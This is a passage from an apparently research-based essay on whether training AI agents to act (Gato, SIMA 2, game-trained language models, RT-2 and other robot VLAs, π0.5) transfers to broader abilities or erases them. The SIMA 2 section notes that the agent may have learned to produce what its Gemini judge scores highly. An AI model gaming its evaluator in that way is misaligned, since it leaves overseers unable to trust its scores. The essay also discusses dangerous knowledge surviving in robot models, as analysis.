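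DeepMind's Gato was the best-known early attempt at a generalist agent. Its single network, with 1.2 billion parameters, played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm (Reed, Żołna et al., *A Generalist Agent*, 2022).

### One stream of tokens

Gato works like a language model, which takes in a sequence of numbered tokens and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into such a sequence. Each word or part of a word became a number from 0 to 31,999, and each button press became a number below 1,024. Images were cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Joint positions and movements vary continuously, so the team scaled their values to between −1 and 1 and sorted them into 1,024 bins, numbered 32,000 to 33,023. To control a robot, Gato predicted the next action tokens, and software turned them back into movements.

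Most of Gato's training data came from specialist programs, each already good at one task. Gato learned to imitate them by behaviour cloning, and learned to predict text in the same way. Images and other observations were only inputs, so Gato was not directly trained to predict what its surroundings would do next.

The 604 tasks were less varied than their number suggests, since 254 of them took place in one 3D simulator and 79 were Atari games. For each simulated task, Reed and colleagues set random play at 0% and the specialist's performance at 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, did so at 44. Gato had spent about a fifth of its training on Atari, so learning everything else reduced its Atari performance. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network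 might close the gap, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

### Where other tasks helped

To test whether Gato's training helped with new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the data. They then fine-tuned several versions of a smaller Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each omitted task and compared the results. They had hoped Gato could learn a task from a demonstration in its prompt, but its context window was too short to hold enough of one, so they relied on fine-tuning instead.

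| New task | Earlier training on all other data | Earlier training on similar tasks only | Earlier training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than similar tasks alone | Near the maximum score | Some benefit |
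| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

Training on a wide range of tasks clearly helped with two of the four. Both involve moving a simulated body without images, and Gato's data contained many other tasks of that kind. Text and pictures helped only in the 3D world, perhaps because its scenes look fairly natural. Nothing helped with boxing, and Reed and colleagues suspected this was because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

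Reed and colleagues also tested Gato on a real robot. Gato had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and they fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already seen more than 15,000 recordings of the same robot stacking blocks, so this comparison doesn't show that training on chat or Atari helped. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* reports that without fine-tuning, Gato successfully stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about 50% of the time, compared with 49% for a specialist.

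Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, wrote that solving the remaining problems of scale "is what will deliver AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as reported in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, dismissed the idea and called Gato far from intelligent in MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind’s New AI Model Misses What’s Actually Cool About It* (2022). Gato's results on new tasks fit Marcus's view of Gato itself better, since transfer was patchy and occurred mostly between similar tasks, but they provide little evidence about what a much larger network would do.

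In the same article, Jacob Andreas of MIT said robots still needed to learn common sense from text, so that a robot asked to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen would know the steps and which cupboard was most likely to hold the tea bags. Gato was a poor test of this idea because text and images made up less than 15% of its training.

### SIMA 2 and the model inside it

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, by contrast, starts with a model that already has this kind of knowledge. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general model, to play video games. SIMA 2 receives the picture on the screen, as a human player would, and produces text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements.

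Most of the game data consists of recordings of people playing. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of these recordings. The team then trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. During fine-tuning, they also mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve SIMA 2's ability to reason and converse.

In the ten games and simulators used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. In games it had not trained on, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1, and did non-trivial tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The tests were hard for people new to the games, who succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. ASKA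 is the better test of generalisation, because the internet is full of material about Minecraft, while ASKA came out only in 2024.

Without the game training, Gemini could hardly play. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite much work on their instructions. The SIMA Team concludes that acting is a distinct ability that does not emerge from training on text and images. That conclusion is too strong, because a model may know what to do in a game and still be unable to turn that knowledge into precise mouse movements within a few seconds.

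*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a survival game called Craftax as a grid of text symbols, with no time pressure from a moving screen. With written guidance and a memory for its plans, the model earned 51% of the maximum reward, although the researchers had not trained it on the game. This result comes from a single episode, but it too suggests that general models can now make many of the decisions in a game if they don't have to handle the controls.

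SIMA 1 shows what game training achieves without Gemini. It had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, and in unfamiliar games it could do little beyond opening a map or picking up a nearby object. SIMA 2 can go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", follow instructions in French or Chinese after game training in English, and chop down a tree when sent pictures of an axe and a tree. SIMA 2 also trained on an additional game, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the game recordings didn't teach it the colour of tomatoes, and Gemini's knowledge is the obvious source of these abilities.

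Learning to act in ten virtual worlds did not make Gemini better at anything else the SIMA Team measured and, judging by these scores, left it somewhat narrower. After all its training, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on hard science questions. These are relative falls, so a science score of 60 would drop to about 48. A fall of nearly a fifth is too large to call minor, as the team does, although other researchers have found that training only on actions can do much worse damage, destroying a model's ability to converse. Forgetting may also have hidden some small benefit from the games.

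### Learning from its own play

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without recordings of people playing it. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, it at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but by the end it passed them all. Its average score rose above that of experienced human players.

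The same kind of Gemini judge provided both the training signal and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Progress in the game was a more independent check. With a person giving the instructions, the improved version built a shelter within an hour, which was further than the original got. After practising in city scenes generated by Genie 3, the model behind Waymo's simulator, SIMA 2 also did better at most tasks in natural landscapes. This is real transfer to unfamiliar places, though nearly all the tasks consisted of finding something and going to it.

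SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning and checking. It remembers only a short stretch of play because a longer memory would slow it down. It also struggles with precise movements and complicated 3D scenes. Google DeepMind's website still featured SIMA 2 in October 2026, when *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Genie 3's successor.

Other researchers have also found that training on many games helps with new ones. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a network trained by imitation on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In games it had not seen, it succeeded up to 52% more often, in relative terms, than networks trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human scores in unfamiliar browser games, but these were the best of at least five runs, and the games paused while the model computed its next move.

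### From Snake to mathematics

The by-product claim depends on gains outside games. The best-known evidence of such gains comes from *Play to Generalize*, in which Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on two simple games. In one, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In the other, the model sees two pictures of an object and has to say whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model trained on 36,000 examples of each game and earned a reward for correct answers, with a small bonus for using the right format.

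Xie and colleagues then tested the model on mathematics problems with pictures, on geometry, and on arithmetic about scenes made of blocks. They compared it with versions of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained on mathematics. They also changed parts of the Snake training to see which ones mattered.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Block arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
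| Both games | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics problems (MM-Eureka) | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 |
| Snake only | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, with random moves marked correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Snake, by imitation | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

Training on the games raised the mathematics score by 2.9 points, slightly more than training on mathematics did. This is surprising, and the control with random moves makes it more convincing, because the model gained almost nothing when the rewards were meaningless. The large lead over MM-Eureka in geometry is less impressive. It depends on one test where MM-Eureka scored 3.8 and the untrained model scored 45.6, which looks more like a problem with the format of MM-Eureka's answers than a loss of ability. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka was ahead.

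The gain in mathematics also depended on hints in the prompts. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write advice for Snake in mathematical terms, such as calculating the distance to each apple along the grid. Training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with this advice, but by only 0.3 without it. Much of the gain therefore came from practising mathematical reasoning that the advice had added to the game. Block arithmetic improved greatly even without the hints, but several models trained on other material made similar gains, so the original model was probably performing below its ability on that test.

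Learning to play well isn't enough for transfer either, since imitation training on the same Snake data made the model worse at mathematics. The task was also very different from controlling a robot in a kitchen, because the model answered questions about positions from games that another program had played, and its moves didn't affect what happened next.

### Contrary and later results

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a different outcome. A text-only Qwen model of about the same size, trained on simplified versions of Tetris and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), improved at other games and at planning problems, but not at school mathematics or at writing database queries. The games, model and tests all differed from those in the earlier experiment, so this isn't an exact replication, but it shows that practice at games doesn't automatically produce the same gains.

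Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026. They used the same method to train three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. On a varied set of reasoning problems, the original model scored 56.0%, the programming version 59.0%, the mathematics version 62.3% and the games version 63.5%. The games version's lead over the mathematics version is too small to rely on, since they trained each version only once, but its gain over the original model is substantial.

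Some of that gain may come from better use of the available space. The original model ran out of room before finishing 23% of its answers, compared with 7% for the games version. The original model already scored 78.6% on competition mathematics, and the games version scored 78.4%. On two tests of repairing real software, the games version scored 2.4 points lower on one and 0.9 points higher on the other, and neither change was statistically clear. Training on a hundred games made the model better at short reasoning puzzles but had no clear effect on harder work in mathematics or programming.

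### New ability or old ability drawn out

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it something new or by making it use what it already knew more often. The second effect can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rewarding one Qwen model's answers at random raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Since random rewards can't teach mathematics, the 21.4-point gain came from what the model already knew. Random rewards did little for two other families of models, or made them worse.

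Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model could complete more than half of the test's problems from the first 60% of each, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to recall and to learning the answer format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more generally that even random updates can reinforce a useful habit if the starting model already has it. This can't fully explain Xie and colleagues' result, because their random rewards had almost no effect. But correct rewards can also draw out existing abilities, and more efficiently than random ones.

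The pattern of transfer suggests that this often happens. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested it on all four. Puzzle training raised its mathematics score by 18 points, but mathematics training raised its puzzle score by only 4. If puzzles taught general reasoning, mathematics should have taught it too, and raised the puzzle score by more. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few puzzles in pretraining, so almost any practice could bring out its mathematics, while it had to learn the puzzles from scratch. Consistent with this, *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on games improved markedly at algebra even though it remained poor at the games.

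More direct evidence comes from agents. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to act in four environments and found that they also became better at answering questions about what they saw. Practice at acting had taught the models to use information they already had. The part of the network that processes images had hardly changed, and making a model without this training give more weight to the image, with no change to its parameters, recovered part of the improvement.

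*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a result that points the other way. After later training that consisted only of logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model could solve more of the hard mathematics problems than before when given many attempts at each. Greater consistency alone would help less on this test, because the original model could also find its rare correct answers by trying repeatedly. The puzzles may therefore have taught the model to combine steps in new ways. But solving logic puzzles on paper hardly counts as acting, and the model still needed the mathematics it had learned in pretraining.

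Training models to act has so far improved them mostly at other acting tasks, in new games, menus and landscapes. Outside games, it has produced modest gains in reasoning that depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand, and in SIMA 2 it came with losses. Little of this evidence concerns the abilities that would make a system dangerous. The closest example is in *Stratagem* (2026), where a model that practised text games against itself was tested on an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. It did slightly better than a model trained by an earlier method, with an advantage of 0.08, less than half its advantage at Snake.

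## What moves between language models and robot arms

SIMA 2's knowledge of tomatoes came from Gemini, and it lost some of Gemini's skill at science while it was trained to play games. Researchers can study both effects more closely in robot arms. They have trained many arms with and without a general model, and some researchers later tested how much of the general model's knowledge remained.

### Turning a question-answering model into a policy

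*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) set out the method from which later VLAs developed. The method starts with vision-language models that Google had already trained, the largest with 55 billion parameters. Most of the training data was about a billion image-text pairs from the web, selected from ten billion in 109 languages.

The team first wrote movements as text. Each movement consists of the usual seven numbers for the hand and gripper, plus a signal to stop or carry on. The team split each number's range into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number as a word. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a forward movement of 1 centimetre becomes "153". One of the models already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. The other didn't, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins.

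Next they turned recordings of people operating robots into questions and answers. Each question contains a camera image and an instruction, such as opening a drawer, and the answer is a string of numbers that encodes the operator's movement. The model learns these answers as it learned everything else, by predicting the next token, which here amounts to behaviour cloning. Google had made the recordings with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen.

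The team also kept the original web material in RT-2's training mix, with robot recordings making up between half and two-thirds of the total, so the model could still answer questions about photographs while it learned to move. When RT-2 controls a robot, software restricts its output to tokens that represent movements. The largest version was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and chose one to three movements a second. Sony's table tennis robot sets new targets about ten times as often.

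Many later VLAs produce movements with a smaller network attached to the vision-language model, which engineers call an action head or action expert. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, train theirs by a method called flow matching. Let *A* be the list of numbers for a movement that a human operator made, and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. The software blends them as

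*A*_τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict *A* − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. To act, it starts from fresh random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps until it has a usable movement. Each movement in this design lasts 1.6 seconds. As in other VLAs, the training objective doesn't require any prediction of what will happen to the cup.

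### What RT-2 got from the web

Google's earlier robot network, RT-1, is a useful comparison because it learned from the same robot recordings but without a vision-language model. It had only 35 million parameters. Where the table gives two figures, they are for easier and harder versions of the test.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 92% | 91% |
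| New objects | 31%, 43% | 70%, 62% |
| New backgrounds | 71%, 9% | 96%, 48% |
| New surroundings | 26%, 14% | 63%, 35% |
| Average for new objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32% | 62% |
| Instructions using ideas absent from the robot recordings | 17% | 60% |

A network about 1,500 times larger, with knowledge from the web, did no better on familiar instructions, but it did better when the objects, the room or the wording changed. The instructions in the last row included moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, picking up a healthy snack, and a request in Spanish to take an apple to the green glass. RT-2 succeeded 82% of the time when it had to recognise symbols and pictures, but only 25% when it had to do a sum first. Google's *Speaking robot* also reports that RT-2 showed some grasp of how to throw away rubbish without being trained to do it, including that a banana peel becomes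 rubbish once somebody has eaten the banana.

RT-2 thus brought knowledge of celebrities into an office kitchen, where it was of no use for the original tasks. An owner might want some knowledge of this kind, because "give it to the man with glasses" is a natural request to make of a robot. But it came with the underlying model, along with whatever else that model had learned from the web, and the builders didn't select it item by item.

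Size alone doesn't explain RT-2's advantage. When Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on robot data, it did very badly. Versions fine-tuned on both web and robot data also coped better with new conditions than versions fine-tuned on robot data alone. The team thought this was because the models trained on both forgot less of their earlier training.

RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or gripping an object by its handle, because the recordings contained few or no examples of these movements. In a separate test, it pushed the correct object, a pen, which then rolled off the table. Robots still struggle with tasks they haven't been trained on, even when they can follow a video of a person doing the task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-WAM*, report that a model with this ability succeeded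 47.0% of the time on seven such tasks in simulation, 29.5 percentage points above the best rival.

One version of RT-2 learned to write a short phrase before each movement. When asked for an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. The team called the phrase a plan, but it was closer to naming the next step, because the model didn't compare the predicted results of different actions.

### Skills from other robots

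Web data can't teach a network how to move a particular arm, but data from other robots might. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms. They put every arm's data in the same format, with one camera view and seven numbers for movement, but didn't align the arms' coordinates, so the same seven numbers could produce quite different movements in two robots.

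The pooled data helped laboratories with few recordings of their own. On four of five small datasets, RT-1 trained on the mixture beat the method that the dataset's creators had developed for it, and its average success rate across the five was 50% higher. In Google's kitchen, where recordings were plentiful, the mixture lowered RT-1's success rate from 92% to 73%, while the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 reached 91%. RT-1, the smaller network, seems to have lacked the capacity to learn the whole mixture, much as Gato did with Atari.

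The clearest transfer involved skills that a small robot arm called the WidowX had practised and Google's robot hadn't. RT-2 succeeded at 27.3% of these tasks when trained only on Google's recordings, and at 75.8% when other robots' recordings were added. Without the main WidowX dataset, the figure fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on that dataset. RT-2's success rate with unfamiliar objects and places stayed at about 62% with or without the other robots' recordings.

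Web pretraining mattered for both kinds of test. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2 scored 44.4% on the other robot's skills and 52% in unfamiliar conditions, but without web pretraining it scored 0% and 1%. These results show that a very large network can't learn from robot recordings alone when there are so few of them. They don't show that manual work requires everything such a network learns from the web, because RT-1 had learned the kitchen tasks with far less pretraining. It used an image network that had been trained to classify photographs and a small pretrained network for processing sentences.

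### Specialists and pretrained models at Toyota

Few robotics studies run enough trials to measure how much broad training helps. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute comparison that Rivière and Denain cite, is an exception. The team pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of recordings, including its own recordings of more than 500 tasks, and fine-tuned copies on one task each. It compared each copy with a specialist, a network of the same design trained only on that task. The people running the real-world trials didn't know which network was controlling the robot.

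The specialists' design also included an image encoder pretrained on pictures and captions, so the study measures what practice at many robot tasks adds and provides little evidence about what knowledge from the web adds. The tallies count only statistically clear differences.

| Tasks | Pretrained model better | No clear difference | Specialist better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar tasks in simulation | 3 | 12 | 1 |
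| The same 16 with changed lighting, colours and textures | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 familiar tasks on real robots | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 new, complicated tasks on real robots | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Specialist models did about as well as the pretrained model on most short, familiar tasks in simulation, as long as the scene stayed the same. They did better on only one, turning a cup upside down, where the pretrained model failed to leave its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. Changes in lighting and colour reduced the specialists' performance much more than the pretrained model's.

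The new tasks included coring and slicing an apple, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, and setting a breakfast table. Neither the pretrained model nor the specialists finished the tasks often, so the team also counted the steps each completed. By that measure, the pretrained model was clearly ahead on four of the five tasks. No specialist finished setting the table. A pretrained model trained on only 15% of the demonstrations did better than the specialist trained on all of them. Overall, pretraining cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five.

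This strongly supports the claim that broad training is the cheapest way to build a capable robot, at least where "broad" means many manual tasks. It gives weaker support to the claim that such training is necessary, because a company willing to record several times as many demonstrations could often have matched the pretrained model with a specialist, though nobody knows whether that would have worked for the breakfast table.

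Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was no better than the specialists overall and worse at some real tasks. Performance rose smoothly with more pretraining data, at least across the amounts the team tried. The team also reports a mistake in how it scaled some of that data, which probably made the pretrained model slightly worse. It warns that many robotics papers report so few trials that their results may be noise.

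### Whether a better general model makes a better robot

If manual work drew on general intelligence, a more capable vision-language model ought to make a more skilful robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* by turning nine open models into vision-language-action models (VLAs) in the same way. Each model got the same simple action head, which added less than 1% to its parameters, and the same training on robot recordings. They then tested the VLAs in three simulators. Performance in Calvin is measured by how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes, and in the other two by success rate.

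| Starting model | Parameters | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

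In each simulator, one of the two smallest of the nine models scored best. Models that were better at answering questions about pictures also did better in Calvin, but there was no apparent relation in the other two simulators. Small differences in the table mean little. Each SimplerEnv figure, for example, comes from 96 attempts and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Making the general model 15 times larger brought no consistent benefit, though the largest model uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time.

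Some pretraining was essential. When networks of the same kind were trained from scratch, their performance collapsed on the Calvin and SimplerEnv benchmarks. The robot therefore gains a lot from a modest general model but little or no further benefit from a more capable one, which suggests that it uses only part of what the model learned.

What transfers from language models to robot arms seems to be mostly visual, and it needs reworking. When Zhang and colleagues froze the image-processing part of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that robot training couldn't change it, the model's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 2.82, well below that of a 3-billion-parameter version with nothing frozen. Freezing the table that turns words into numbers made much less difference. The team concluded that a model that has learned to describe a scene still hasn't learned to pick out the visual details needed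 to control an arm, such as exactly where the edge of a handle is.

Knowledge of language matters more when the job depends on words. Lin and colleagues, also at Toyota, compared 89 VLAs after adding different kinds of material to robot training, including questions about pictures and written descriptions of videos of people. Neither of these made a significant difference to familiar tasks, but both helped with new tasks, some of which required the robot to tell fruit from vegetables, and with requests for "writing tools" when the robot had learned about pens. Trained on all the helpful kinds of material together, the robot succeeded at 72.6% of the new tasks in simulation.

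These gains seem to conflict with another VLM4VLA result, in which extra training on similar questions, some from the same dataset, gave no benefit. The tests probably explain the difference. Calvin changes how the scene looks but keeps the kinds of task the robot has practised, so better knowledge of categories helps less. Lin and colleagues also had their robots write out their reasoning before each movement, but this didn't help in simulation.

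These results suggest that tabletop tasks such as stacking blocks need only a fairly small model, not a frontier one. RT-1 handled more than 200 familiar instructions with 35 million parameters, and models with about 2 billion do as well as any in a matched comparison. Broader knowledge might help more in unfamiliar homes than in these simulators.

### What robot training erases

General models help robots, but most of the evidence suggests that training on robot tasks harms a general model's other abilities. A vision-language-action model (VLA) stores its knowledge of language and its control of the arm in the same weights. If the training data contains only movements, a change that improves the grip on a cup can ruin the model's ability to read a bar chart, and nothing in training penalises that loss. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

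*ChatVLA* (2025) distinguishes two causes of the trouble. Robot training overwrites the links between images and words, and when a network trains on conversation and control together, the two compete. *ChatVLA* addresses this by training the model on control first, gradually reintroducing pictures and text, and giving the two kinds of work partly separate weights. The resulting model was competitive at answering questions about pictures, and it also beat OpenVLA and other VLAs at 25 tasks on real robots.

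*Actions as Language* (2025) tested several VLAs on general questions about images. OpenVLA and a related model, ECoT, had lost much of the ability of the vision-language model they came from. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 also scored poorly on most of the tests, even though its training had included ordinary images and text. The models differed in size, which makes the comparison less exact. Lin and colleagues controlled for such differences better by starting all their VLAs from the same 3-billion-parameter model. They also found that training only on robot data damaged the model's understanding of images and text, and that adding the right vision-language material restored it.

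*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is about continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. Its title sounds like a contradiction but isn't one, because a VLA could remember every task it had learned and still be unable to explain a cartoon.

### Blocking the gradients

Robot builders have a practical reason to prevent forgetting, because a robot that no longer understands language well tends to ignore what people tell it. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes Physical Intelligence's remedy, which changes how error signals spread through the network during training.

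Suppose the vision-language model has weights θ and turns the camera image and instruction into an internal summary *z*. The action expert has weights φ and turns *z* into a movement, and *L* measures how far that movement is from the operator's. Training works out how *L* would change with each weight, which is the gradient, and adjusts the weights to reduce *L*. For the vision-language model, the gradient is

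∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*L*/∂*z*)(∂*z*/∂θ).

The first factor comes back through the action expert, whose weights are random at the start of robot training. At first, this factor therefore carries very little useful information, yet it changes weights that took an enormous amount of text and pictures to train. Knowledge insulation treats *z* as a constant, which sets this gradient to zero for θ, the vision-language model's weights. The action expert still receives the summary, and its weights φ are still updated from the errors. The vision-language model learns about the robot separately, by predicting movements as tokens, and can keep training on ordinary pictures and text.

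Robots that Physical Intelligence trained this way followed instructions better than its earlier π0 model, and better than a version whose parts were trained together without the block. Another earlier model, which wrote its movements as tokens, also followed instructions well but took twice as long to clear a table. These tests measured how well the robots followed instructions, not their general knowledge. The company hypothesizes, plausibly, that the robots did better because they had forgotten less. Movement tokens may also need a lot of data to be useful. When Lin and colleagues trained a vision-language model on tokens of the same type, their robots got worse at new tasks, though less so when the training data included recordings from more robots.

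*Actions as Language* relies mainly on a different method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, so removing the correction restores the original model. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction made by multiplying a 4,096 by 16 table by a 16 by 4,096 table has only about 131,000 to learn. *Actions as Language* credits LoRA for most of its model's success in keeping its general knowledge.

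Forgetting is therefore a poor safety measure. A VLA that can no longer answer questions is less useful to someone who wants to misuse it, but developers are trying to preserve those abilities for good commercial reasons. If they succeed, the robot's software will keep whatever dangerous knowledge the original model had, even if it outputs only movements.

### Robot data as a teacher

Robot recordings can improve a model's grasp of physical situations if researchers turn them into questions. *VLM4VLA* used a set of 667,000 questions that other researchers had made from 176,000 robot recordings, such as whether an attempt had succeeded. After training on it, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60% better on the set's own test. The gain is narrow because the test contained the same kinds of question, and the training included no practice at moving an arm. When turned into a VLA, the improved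 model controlled a simulated robot slightly worse than the original did.

None of these studies found that learning to control an arm made a model better at anything outside robotics. They are good evidence against the simple form of the by-product claim, in which manual skill automatically brings broad ability, but they don't rule out a weaker form. The models were small, with a few billion parameters in most of the tests of forgetting, and they learned mainly by imitating people. Imitation may partly explain the lack of improvement, as it seemed to when a Qwen model learned Snake. A large model that learned housework by trial and error might still improve at other things. Giving it the same mathematics, programming and persuasion tests before and after training would show whether it did.

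## Robots in homes they have never seen

Most tests of robot arms take place at a table, or in a kitchen where the robot has already practised. A robot that a family buys will have to work in a home where it has never practised. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 model to do this, and Black, Brown and colleagues tested it in three real homes that were not used in its training (*π0.5*, 2025). A wheeled robot with two arms had to put dishes in the sink, put items away in a drawer and collect clothes in a laundry basket. It received one short instruction for each job and chose the steps itself. The jobs often took two to five minutes.

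The team reports that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes. The scores include partial credit, so a robot that gets half the dishes into the sink scores about 50%. π0.5 could also make beds, hang up towels and spend 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that its arm hid from the camera. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

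### A hundred homes and much else

Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. These made up 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed robot arms in a wide range of homes, many kinds of laboratory robot, and web pictures with captions, questions or labelled objects. People had also divided recordings of long jobs into short steps and named each step. In the second stage, the team dropped the laboratory recordings and added sessions in which an expert directed the robot through a job step by step.

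To measure the effect of the number of homes, the team trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of examples each time. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved as the number of locations rose. The version trained on 104 locations made beds and put away dishes, laundry and small items about as well as one trained in the test homes.

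Training on the 104 locations worked only in combination with data from other robots and other tasks. Without that data, the model did much worse, and so did even a version trained in the test homes.

Removing the recordings of either fixed arms or laboratory robots made the robot clearly worse at tidying the mock homes, and removing both made it worse still. Removing the web pictures made no clear difference to tidying, but it made the robot worse at finding an unfamiliar kind of object when asked for it by name, and at choosing the next step of a long job.

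So data from other robots seems to provide the manual skill, while web data provides the names and uses of things. But even the version trained without web pictures started from a vision-language model that had already learned from the web. The experiment shows that the robot could tidy without more web pictures during robot training, but not that it could have managed without that earlier learning.

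### Choosing the next step

π0.5 handles a long job by naming one short sub-task at a time. If *g* is the instruction, *o* is what the robot currently observes, *u* is the sub-task and *a* is a short burst of movement, then

π(*a*, *u* | *o*, *g*) = π(*u* | *o*, *g*) × π(*a* | *o*, *u*).

The same network does both parts. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom" and a view of the room, it produces a phrase such as "pick up pillow", then movements that fit the phrase. The last factor doesn't contain *g*, so the instruction affects the arms only through the phrase.

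A robot can do a lot of housework this way without planning it. The network chooses a step that suits the room as it looks now, and chooses again when the room has changed. The untidy room prompts each step, much as an open packet and a spoon prompt someone making instant coffee.

Black and colleagues also let other systems choose the sub-tasks while π0.5 controlled the arms. The general language model GPT-4 did worst, although the team had described the job to it and given it a list of common sub-tasks. π0.5 itself did best, ahead of even a human expert. A version that named no sub-tasks while working, but had learned to name them in training, came second. GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than π0.5 but no training on robot data, and the team concluded that a general model needs such training to direct a robot well. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence of what current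 models could do in the same role.

### The Robot Olympics

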